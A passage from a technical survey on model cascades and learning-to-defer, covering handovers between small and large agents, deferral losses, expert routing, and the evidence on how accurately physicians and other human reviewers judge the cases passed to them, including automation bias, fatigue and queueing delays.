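| Large model only | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Hand over the files and full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Hand over the files and a summary by the small model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Hand over only the files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
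| Discard everything and restart | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Passing the small model's full history to the large model closed only 47% of the gap between the two Claude models and 36% of the gap between the GPT models. With Claude, it also cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start, because Haiku takes many more steps than Opus and that long record stays in Opus's context as it works. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus cost less and solved more tasks. With the GPT models, restarting cost only one cent more than handing over the files alone, and the share of tasks solved was 4 percentage points higher. The solve rates for restarting are the large model's own rates, because it starts from the original task.

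The small model's mistakes evidently mislead the large one. This supports the ordinary cascade design, in which the second model answers the original query from scratch. Very hard tasks may be an exception. On these, handing over a summary or only the files cost less than using Opus alone and closed 65% to 74% of the gap, but that finding rests on about 24 tasks per comparison.

The history was useful in the opposite direction, when Opus started the task and Haiku finished it. With the full history, they solved 65.6% of the tasks at a cost of $0.51, compared with 54.6% at $0.41 for Haiku alone on the same tasks. Without the history, they solved 60.9%. *Delegent* (2026) lets a large model delegate parts of a programming task to a small one at any point. This cut the cost to 34% of the original with GPT-6.1-Sol, which normally spends many steps testing and fixing its code. With Claude Opus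 5.5, which plans first and takes far fewer steps, the cost fell only to 69%.

Ganz and colleagues fixed the switching points in advance, so many of the tasks they handed over were ones that the small model would have solved. A practical system has to notice when the small model is in trouble. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, trained a rule to do this without an extra model call. It adds up warning signs as the agent works, such as repeated actions, invalid actions and lack of progress. The score after each step is

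score = (chance that the large model can do the task) × (chance that the warning signs have reached the point for a handover)

Suppose the large model has an 80% chance of success. After five steps the second factor is 0.3 and the score is 0.24. After eight steps the factor is 0.75 and the score is 0.60, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 hands the task to the large model at that point. If the large model had only a 40% chance of success, the score could never reach 0.5, and the system would not hand over a task that the large model would probably fail too.

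Training data is hard to get, because finding the right moment for a handover requires trying the large model from every step. Lei and Huang ran each model once on every training task. For tasks where only the large model succeeded, a "teacher" read the small model's record and marked a range of steps, such as six to eight, at which a handover would still have helped. They trained the handover rule on the whole range, since the teacher often can't tell which step is best.

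With this rule, the system solved 159 of 274 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, compared with 137 when the handover came at a fixed step, at similar cost. The exact timing of the handover may not matter much, because handovers at neighbouring steps often worked as well. In both systems the large model continued from the current state, so the comparison doesn't show whether restarting would have been better, as it was for software.

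Sometimes the larger model recovers by changing the method. *LEASH* (2026) describes an agent that had to standardise the fonts in a presentation and kept clicking on an unresponsive macro window. The system detected the problem from statistical scores and handed the task to a stronger agent at step 11. The stronger agent wrote a short program instead and finished the task in 27 actions. When it ran alone, it reached its limit of 50 without finishing. This is one of three cases chosen as illustrations, so it doesn't show how often this works.

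## Deciding which questions go to a person

The rule for two models still holds when a person replaces the larger model, but how likely the person is to be right is much harder to measure. A designer can run a large model on 10,000 test queries at modest cost, while a specialist who takes ten minutes per query would need almost 1,700 hours to answer them.

Learning to defer means using records of how a model and an expert have performed to train a rule that chooses between them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the problem to 2018 work by Madras and colleagues.

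### The loss for a model and a person together

Let h be the model's answer to a query, m the person's answer and y the right answer. Let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it keeps the model's answer, and let c be the cost of consulting the person, measured in errors. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

loss = (1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × ([m ≠ y] + c)

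The system's loss consists of the model's errors on the queries it keeps, and the person's errors plus the cost of asking, c, on the queries it defers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when asking costs nothing, the average loss is lowest if the system defers exactly those queries on which the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. When asking has a cost, the person's probability of being right must exceed the model's by at least c.

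A threshold on the model's confidence does not account for the person's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 70% of a certain kind of query, the person is right on 60%, and the system defers whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, the system sends these queries to the person, who is less accurate. Over 100 such queries, this results in 40 errors instead of 30 and requires 100 consultations. The same threshold also leaves the model to answer queries on which it is right 85% of the time and the person 99%.

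The system has to estimate the person's accuracy for each kind of query, because people are better at some kinds than others. In a dataset that Mozannar and Sontag used, crowd workers labelled small photographs, and the average worker recognised 97.8% of horses but only 91.0% of cats. A person may also have information that the system lacks. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may be right about an ambiguous X-ray, and the system has to predict this from the X-ray alone.

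### Deferral as an extra answer

A neural network learns by making many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss above gives no such direction, because a small change in the weights usually changes no decisions, so the number of errors stays the same. Researchers therefore train on a substitute, usually called a surrogate loss, that changes smoothly with the weights.

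Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. A network that chooses among K answers gets K + 1 outputs, and a standard formula turns these into positive shares that add up to 1. Let s(y) be the share on the right answer and s(defer) the share on deferring. For each training query:

substitute loss = −log s(y) − [m = y] × log s(defer)

The first term gets smaller as the network puts a larger share on the right answer. The second gets smaller as the network puts a larger share on deferring, but it counts only if the person answered this query correctly. Suppose the network is deciding whether a student's explanation meets a criterion, and it puts 0.5 on "met", which is right, 0.2 on "not met" and 0.3 on deferring. If the person was wrong, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the person was right, the loss is 0.69 − log 0.3 = 1.90, and the network can reduce it by moving some of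 its share to deferring.

Over many similar queries, the two rewards balance. Let q be the person's chance of being right. The loss is lowest when the share on each answer is that answer's chance of being right divided by 1 + q, and the share on deferring is q divided by 1 + q. If "met" is right 70% of the time, the best shares are:

| Person's accuracy | "Met" | "Not met" | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
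| 60% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 | Answer "met" |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.47 | Defer |

The system picks the option with the largest share. Since every share has the same divisor, that option is always the most likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is therefore consistent, meaning that a system that minimises the substitute loss also makes the decisions that minimise the true loss.

An inconsistent loss can fail badly. When Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to a task with ten classes of photograph, the system learned never to defer. During training, the network's own loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so having the network classify the photograph always appeared better than deferring it.

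Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any rule. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes a 2023 result by Mozannar, Lang and colleagues that when a network can represent only some rules, minimising the 2020 loss may fail to find an error-free rule even if one is among them.

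*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lists further weaknesses that later work has tried to fix, including miscalibration and underfitting. The formula for the best shares suggests how both can arise. A designer can calculate the person's accuracy from the share on deferring, as s(defer) / (1 − s(defer)). But an imperfectly trained network can give deferral a share of 0.6, which implies that the person is right 150% of the time. And if the person is right on 95% of queries, the best share for the right answer is never above 1/1.95, or 51%, so the loss discourages the network from answering confidently even where it could.

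### Training the model and the rule together or separately

Mozannar and Sontag's one-stage method trains the model and the deferral rule together, which allows the model to specialise in what the person does badly. Suppose a small model can reach 95% accuracy on either algebra or geometry, but only 75% on each if it learns both. The person is right on 95% of algebra questions and guesses on geometry. A model trained alone learns both subjects, and if the system then defers the algebra questions to the person, it is right 85% of the time on an even mix. A model trained with the deferral rule can concentrate on geometry, which raises the system's accuracy to 95%.

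In 200 trials on artificial data of this kind, one-stage training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when the loss gave no weight to the right answer on queries that the expert gets right. With half or full weight, the two methods performed equally well.

The one-stage system's advantage also depends on the amount of training data. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognised five of ten classes of photograph perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the one-stage system was right on 70.1% of test images, compared with 62.3% for a system with one network trained to classify and another trained to predict the expert's accuracy. With all 50,000 training images, the difference was about one percentage point, averaged over experts who knew different numbers of classes.

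In another experiment, the simulated expert gave each photograph one of its roughly fifty real labels from the crowd workers, drawn at random, and was right 95.2% of the time. The one-stage system scored 96.3% and the separately trained one 95.1%, about the same as the expert alone. The one-stage system deferred 48% of the photographs, compared with 21% for the other. If a consultation costs more than about 4% of what an error costs, the extra consultations cost more than the errors they prevent. Both systems were trained without a consultation cost, so this comparison doesn't show which would do better if trained with one.

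The one-stage system and the separately trained one performed about equally well on text. The task was to classify 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, with a small network and a simulated expert. For one expert, the one-stage system was right on 92.9% of tweets and the separately trained one on 92.4%.

The tweet experiment also showed that deferral can widen the gap in error rates between groups, which overall accuracy does not measure. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When a separately trained rule combined them, the gap rose to 0.449, and one-stage training did not reduce it significantly. An operator should therefore check error rates by group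 for the whole system, even if the model and the expert each look acceptable alone.

In two-stage training, the designer first trains a model, or takes an existing one, and leaves it fixed. The designer then trains only the deferral rule on the expert's answers. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) say this approach is preferable for large language models because retraining them can be too expensive and their training data may be private. Jitkrittum and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues also leave both models fixed when they train their rules.

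The fixed model becomes one answerer among several. Let cost(k) be the cost of choosing answerer k on a training query, counting both its error and its price, and let C be the highest possible cost. The rule gives each answerer a share s(k), and the substitute loss is

−Σ (C − cost(k)) × log s(k), summed over all k

Suppose the small model is wrong, which carries a penalty of 1, while the large model is right at a price of 0.1 and the person is right at a price of 0.3. If C is 1.3, subtracting these values from C gives weights of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.0, so training moves the largest share to the large model.

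A fixed model can't specialise in what the person does badly. This limitation probably matters less for large language models than for the small networks in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, because one-stage training helped most when data or model capacity was scarce. But there is little direct evidence about language models paired with people. In the studies discussed in this section, every experiment with a language model used other models or an answer key as the expert, and the experiments that used real people's labels or accuracy were on images.

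### Getting by with few expert labels

A deferral rule learns where a person makes mistakes from examples of those mistakes, and good experts make few. Burleigh's raters disagreed with the majority about 3.4% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 ratings by one person would contain only about 34 disagreements.

In the crowd-worker experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had expert labels for only 5,000 photographs. They trained a network on those to predict whether the expert would be wrong, used its predictions to fill in the missing information for another 50,000, and trained the system on all 55,000. This method gave the 96.3% accuracy. Training first on the 50,000 photographs and then adjusting the system on the 5,000 gave 96.0%, so filling in the labels helped only slightly.

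With several experts, the designer can also choose whom to ask. Standard two-stage training needs every expert's answer to every training query. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that consults at most one expert per training query. The algorithm keeps a set of deferral rules that still look plausible. For each query, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to consult that expert when the plausible rules disagree more about the choice. It then weights each answer to make up for the ones not collected. If there are four experts and the chance of consulting the chosen one is 50%, the answer had a one-in-eight chance of being collected, so it counts eight times.

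On ten standard datasets, the algorithm was about as accurate as standard training. It used roughly 35% to 40% as many expert answers when there were two classes and less than 30% when there were more. Most of this reduction comes from asking one expert instead of all of them. The two-class datasets had two experts, so asking one halves the number of answers, and choosing when to ask removed 20% to 30% of the rest. With 26 experts, one answer per query is less than 4% of the full number. The experts were simulated, and each was always right on one class and guessed on the others. The experiments used no language models.

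A third option is to start without any expert labels and learn during use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* does this with a fixed language model, measuring confidence by how many sampled answers agree. The system has to estimate how often the model is right at each level of agreement, but it gets an expert label only when it defers. If the first three answers checked at some level happen to be right, a simple average gives 100%. The system would then accept every later answer at that level, and the estimate would stay at 100% even if the true figure were 70%.

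The paper's algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. If the expert has checked n answers and all were right, the estimate is

e^(−(log T + log log T) / n)

where T is the number of rounds, each with at most one query. For T = 50,000, as in one of the experiments, three right answers give an estimate of 1.2%, and it takes 60 right answers in a row to pass 80%. The system therefore defers a lot at first and accepts more answers as evidence builds up. The experiments used Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions.

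This method assumes that the expert is always right. The system learns the model's accuracy but not the person's, so unless the cost of asking was high, it would defer queries that the model gets right 70% of the time and the person gets right 60% of the time.

### When one expert is best on most queries

If one answerer is the best choice on most queries, a deferral rule can learn to choose it every time. Cortes and colleagues tested this with three Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters on mathematics and history questions. When only errors counted, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of queries, but a rule trained with the standard two-stage loss sent it 99.6% of them.

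Their method, MILD, gives a larger penalty for overlooking an answerer that is rarely the best choice. During training, it divides the gap between the best answerer's score and the others' scores by a number specific to the best answerer. This number is roughly proportional to the cube root of how often that answerer is best, so it is twice as large for an answerer that is best eight times as often. If the rule scores the best answerer one point too low, the gap might count as 1 for a common choice and 2 for a rare one.

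MILD sent 83.3% of queries to the largest model, close to the ideal share. Its error rate was 42.5%, compared with 43.8% for the standard rule, but both rates varied by about 8 points between runs. Spreading the queries more evenly therefore didn't measurably reduce errors.

The benefit looks larger when using a model carries a penalty. Cortes and colleagues set the penalties at 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 errors for the three models, from largest to smallest. The standard rule then sent every query to the smallest model, for an average loss of 0.928, while MILD used all three and reached 0.813. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of the loss, which adds the penalty to the error. Under that definition, choosing the largest model instead of the smallest lowers the loss on a query by at most 0.1, and choosing the middle one lowers it by at most 0.5. MILD sent 17.9% of the queries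 to the largest model and 8.3% to the middle one, which could lower the average loss by no more than 0.06, about half of the reported gain. Either the experiment scaled the penalties differently or the comparison contains an error.

In a separate set of image experiments, the paper's "real experts" are networks trained on part of the data, not people. Still, a person who is better than the model at nearly everything would create the same imbalance. The rule could learn to defer every query if asking the person is free, and none if it is expensive.

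### Choosing what the expert sees

An expert's accuracy also depends on the information available. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a rule that chooses both an expert and a source of extra information, such as a set of retrieved passages, before seeing what the source contains. For each expert, the best rule finds the option, either a source or no source, with the lowest sum of expected error and fee. It then picks the expert with the lowest sum.

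For example, expert A is wrong 30% of the time without help and 10% of the time with a document that costs 0.05. Expert B is wrong 20% of the time without help and 18% with the document. If both charge the same, the best choice is A with the document, because the error rate and the document's cost add up to only 0.15, although B is more accurate than A when neither has the document.

One natural substitute loss multiplies a term for the expert by a term for the source, but it is inconsistent. Suppose the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without the source and 0.90 with it, while the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the source. In one version of the loss, however, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, and lower is better. Minimizing this loss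 therefore selects the second expert, because the first expert's score includes its high penalty with the source even though the source need not be used.

Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate how often each combination of expert and information source is wrong by comparing it with a reference expert who works without extra information. For example, if the reference expert is wrong on 20% of queries, and a combination is wrong on 10% of the queries the reference expert gets right and 60% of those the reference expert gets wrong, the combination's estimated error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The reference expert's answers are available for every training query, so even queries without purchased information improve the estimate.

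Montreuil and colleagues tested this on FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence. The experts were two Qwen3 models and a smaller language model, and the sources were four sets of retrieved passages. At one level of fees, the average loss was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a consistent loss that treats each combination as a separate class. On fraud detection with three conventional classifiers, the corresponding figures were 0.253 and 0.258. These gains are small, and they were measured on the same data that the researchers used to choose settings.

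The finding about training data may be more useful. For the same number of purchased items, buying some of the sources for many queries gave a lower loss than buying all four for fewer queries. This held at all nine budgets on FEVER and at eight of nine on fraud detection. None of the experts were people, and people may ignore extra information or rely on it too much.

A system can also adjust an expert's answer after receiving it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) does this for numerical predictions. If an examiner consistently gives three marks too many, the system can learn to subtract three, so an examiner who looked too inaccurate to consult becomes worth asking. On four test streams, the method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. However, it needs the true outcome after every prediction and doesn't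 apply directly to written answers.

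## How well people answer the questions passed to them

Many experiments on deferral simulate an expert who is always right. Real experts make mistakes, and their error rate depends on which cases they get, what they see before answering, how long they have been working and how many cases are waiting.

A system can involve a person in three ways:

- the person answers alone, without seeing the model's answer;
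- the person sees the model's answer and then decides;
- the person only approves or rejects the model's answer.

### Deferred cases are harder than average

Experts are usually less accurate on deferred cases than they are overall, because queries that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose an expert is right on 98% of easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and on 83% of hard ones. Overall, the expert is right 95% of the time. But if three-quarters of the deferred cases are hard, the expert's accuracy on them is 0.75 × 83% + 0.25 × 98%, or about 87%. If the model is right on 88% of those cases, deferring them makes the system slightly worse, although someone relying on the 95% figure would expect a gain of seven points.

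In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a system in which the language model Llama 4 Scout searches medical texts and cites its sources. The physicians' initial answers were right 70.8% of the time. The paper's counts imply that these answers were right in 73% of decisions where CORA was right (473 of 644) but only 52% of those where it was wrong (48 of 92). A deferral rule that passed on exactly the model's errors would therefore have given these physicians questions that they get right about half the time.

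### When the person answers alone

A designer can allow for this by measuring the expert's accuracy separately at each level of the model's confidence. CoDoC, a system for medical images that Google researchers and others published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, works this way. An earlier version of the article, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), also describes the system. An existing diagnostic model, which is not a language model, gives each image a confidence score. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinicians are more reliable at that score. If the estimate favours the clinicians, they read the image in their usual way, without AI.

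On one set of American mammograms, CoDoC detected 96.7% of cancers, the same share as the radiologists. It correctly cleared 90.9% of the women without cancer, compared with the radiologists' 84.5%, and needed 53% fewer human readings. The model alone detected 86.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 70.0% of the women without cancer. But in tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved on only three of five commercial models. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC could hardly improve on them even when Dvijotham and colleagues trained the deferral rule on the test data.

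These results come from past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings hypothetical. The radiologists had read all the images during their ordinary work. A radiologist who receives only the difficult images might take more care over each one, or tire sooner.

### When the person sees the model's answer

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement was better. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. The counts of Chanda and colleagues show both:

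| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA was right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician was right | 48 | 31 |
| Both were wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA's help raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians missed 61 right answers by ignoring good advice and 17 by following bad advice.

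On deferred cases, showing the person the model's answer could instead do more harm than good. At the rates in the table, it leads the person to the right answer in 64% of the cases that only the model gets right, and to a wrong answer in 35% of those that only the person gets right. It therefore helps unless the second kind of case is more than about 1.8 times as common as the first. If, among 100 deferred cases, only the model is right on 15 and only the person on 35, showing the answer gains about 10 right answers and loses about 12, so the person should work alone. The rates will differ in other settings, but an operator can measure them.

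When physicians had the right answer and CORA did not, they were less likely to keep their answer if they thought a citation supported CORA. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the difference. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to judge the citations separately from the answer, but physicians who were already starting to agree with CORA may have been more willing to see support in its citations.

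A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that wrong advice does harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly faulty advice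 is worse than none.

Reported rates of over-reliance vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, reports a rate of only 7%, because wrong advice overturned a right judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. But those 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. By the same calculation, the rate for Chanda and colleagues would be 2.3%, although when their physicians were initially right and then received wrong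 advice, they abandoned the right answer 35% of the time. The 35% is more useful to an operator because it still applies when the model's error rate changes.

### Do people and models together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

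The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both, outperforming the people alone by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments with the same design, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

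The kind of task mattered too. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27 against the better of the two. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, although this could be due to chance.

A review of clinical studies agrees with the overall result. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 studies, apparently the same one, found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine attributes this partly to distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

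None of this is direct evidence against deferral, because in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues covered, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, usually on every case. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. The meta-analysis does suggest that a person should make the final decision on the kinds of cases where people are better than the model. Minimizing the learning-to-defer loss leads to the same division of work.

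### Giving the person the model's reasoning

In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) object that ordinary deferral gives the person either a ready-made decision, which may sway them, or no help. They propose that the model write guidance and leave every decision to the person.

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) adds guidance to a deferral system. A small open language model classifies whether reports of spinal scans describe certain kinds of narrowing. When it is uncertain, it passes the case to a person, along with its best reason for the diagnosis, its best reason against, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the model's reason for the diagnosis is that the report describes a narrowed opening pressing on a nerve, its reason against is that the report never names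 the condition, and it gives a probability of 60%.

In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spinal specialists judged the 30 most uncertain cases. They answered first and received guidance only if they disagreed with the model. With guidance, all 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. They could also tell good guidance from bad, since whether they changed their answer depended on whether the model was right.

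The pilot is encouraging because it tested people on the cases a system would defer. But when a participant and the model agreed on a wrong answer, the participant moved on without seeing the reason against it. The guidance also included the model's conclusion, so the gain may have come from learning that the model disagreed rather than from the reasons it gave. To separate the two effects, Strong and colleagues would have needed a group that saw only the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, adding explanations made no significant difference.

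### When the person can only approve or reject

None of the experiments in this section limited people to approving or rejecting an answer, so arguments for or against that limit have to rest on reasoning. Under it, the system returns the answers that the reviewer approves and withholds the rest, which amounts to selective prediction with the reviewer's decision in place of a confidence score.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 deferred queries right, and the reviewer rejects 10 of the 30 wrong answers and 3 of the 70 right ones. The system returns 87 answers, 20 of them wrong. The review lowers the error rate among returned answers from 30% to 23% but leaves 13 queries that still need an answer.

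The assumption that the reviewer catches a third of the errors is not especially pessimistic. When CORA was wrong, the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of 92 decisions, and they had worked out their own answer first. A reviewer who only approves or rejects a finished answer has less reason to do that. On the other hand, some of the physicians may have rejected CORA's wrong answer and chosen a different wrong one, which would count as a success for a reviewer who only has to reject the answer.

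### Accuracy changes during the day

A person's accuracy may fall within a few hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. For every 100 women without cancer, false alarms rose from about 17 to about 28.

Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that accounts for such changes. It considers the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right, and keeps more cases for the model when the expert is doing badly. They tested it on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. Replacing a rule that ignored time with this one raised accuracy with the three experts from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual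 answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Without recent answers, the rule lost at most 0.36 points. An operator who knows that reviewers tend to get worse after two hours could therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable. Recent answers matter more on an unusual day, but the system gets them only for the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when that person has recovered.

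A second test, on chest X-rays, also showed gains, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. The test is therefore a poor guide to how much a hospital would gain.

### The queue for a reviewer

Deferred cases also have to wait. Suppose cases arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, and one reviewer can clear an average of μ an hour. If review times also vary at random (following an exponential distribution), the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

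average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can clear 10 cases an hour:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time per case | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |

If the system handles 100 queries an hour, raising the deferral rate from 8% to 9.5% increases arrivals from 8 to 9.5 an hour and makes the average time four times as long. At 10 arrivals an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

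Each extra case also delays the ones behind it. The total delay it causes, including its own, is μ/(μ − λ)² hours, which is 2.5 hours at 8 arrivals an hour and 40 hours at 9.5. A fixed consultation fee in a deferral rule does not account for this delay.

The rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* accounts for the expert's backlog. It applies Chow's rule, with the cost of abstaining set to the full cost of deferring one more case, including the expert's time and the expected extra delay for everyone. The confidence threshold below which the system defers therefore changes with the backlog. If an error costs $50 and a longer queue raises the cost of deferring from $5 to $20, the threshold falls from 90% to 60%, so the system defers less. In a simulation with medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert finished each case before the next query arrived, but it was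 essential for keeping costs down when cases could pile up.

Because the paper's expert is always right, a long queue adds delay but doesn't reduce accuracy. Real reviewers may hurry when they see a backlog. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of over-reliance stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to get larger. If that holds more widely, a long queue does more harm than the rule accounts for.

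### Remedies and the evidence for them

The operator can require people to record their own answer before they see the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters who answers first, using 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. With conventional resources, clinicians scored 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own first.

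Answering first therefore did not improve accuracy in this trial, perhaps because the AI was good enough that being swayed by it usually helped. It also did not prevent over-reliance among the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who always answered first. Its clearer benefit is that it provides the blind answers an operator needs to measure how accurate the reviewers are on deferred cases and whether showing them the model's answer helps.

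The model, too, should answer without seeing the person's answer, because otherwise its second opinion may mostly repeat the first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not.

**Warnings.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1. Its recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating may work less well on a model's natural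 errors, because other models often make the same ones.

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. In Dvijotham and colleagues' data, this process detected 67.6% of cancers and cleared 96.1% of women without cancer, while the first reader alone detected 62.7% and cleared 92.8%. The second reader can also be an AI model. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because people and models made different errors.

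Double reading turns eight deferred cases an hour into 16 readings, too many for a reviewer who can clear 10. A deferral system can limit the extra work by reserving double reading for the cases it passes on. CoDoC did this with the British mammograms and reduced readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7, with slightly better accuracy than double reading of every case.

An operator can audit reviewers by mixing in cases whose answers are already known. Easy checks can miss a drop in accuracy. Mou and colleagues found nine image annotators who passed the dataset's official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half of a session to the second. Audit cases should be about as hard as the deferred ones and spread over the whole working day.

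Audits are also slow. If a reviewer is right 85% of the time, 100 audit cases measure that accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. A reviewer who handles 80 cases a day, one in 20 of them an audit, needs 25 working days to get through 100 audit cases. Audits can therefore identify a consistently weak reviewer, but not a drop in accuracy that lasts only a morning.

**Limits on workload.** The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is indirect. It comes from the radiologists' results over a morning, the experiments in which a model took over from a tiring expert, and queueing calculations. An operator can cap deferrals at, say, eight an hour per reviewer, but the system must then answer or decline the remaining doubtful queries itself. Adding a reviewer is often better. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer who works at the same speed and shares the queue cuts the average time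 per query from two hours to under eight minutes, although each reviewer is then idle about half the time.

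## Cascades that end with a person

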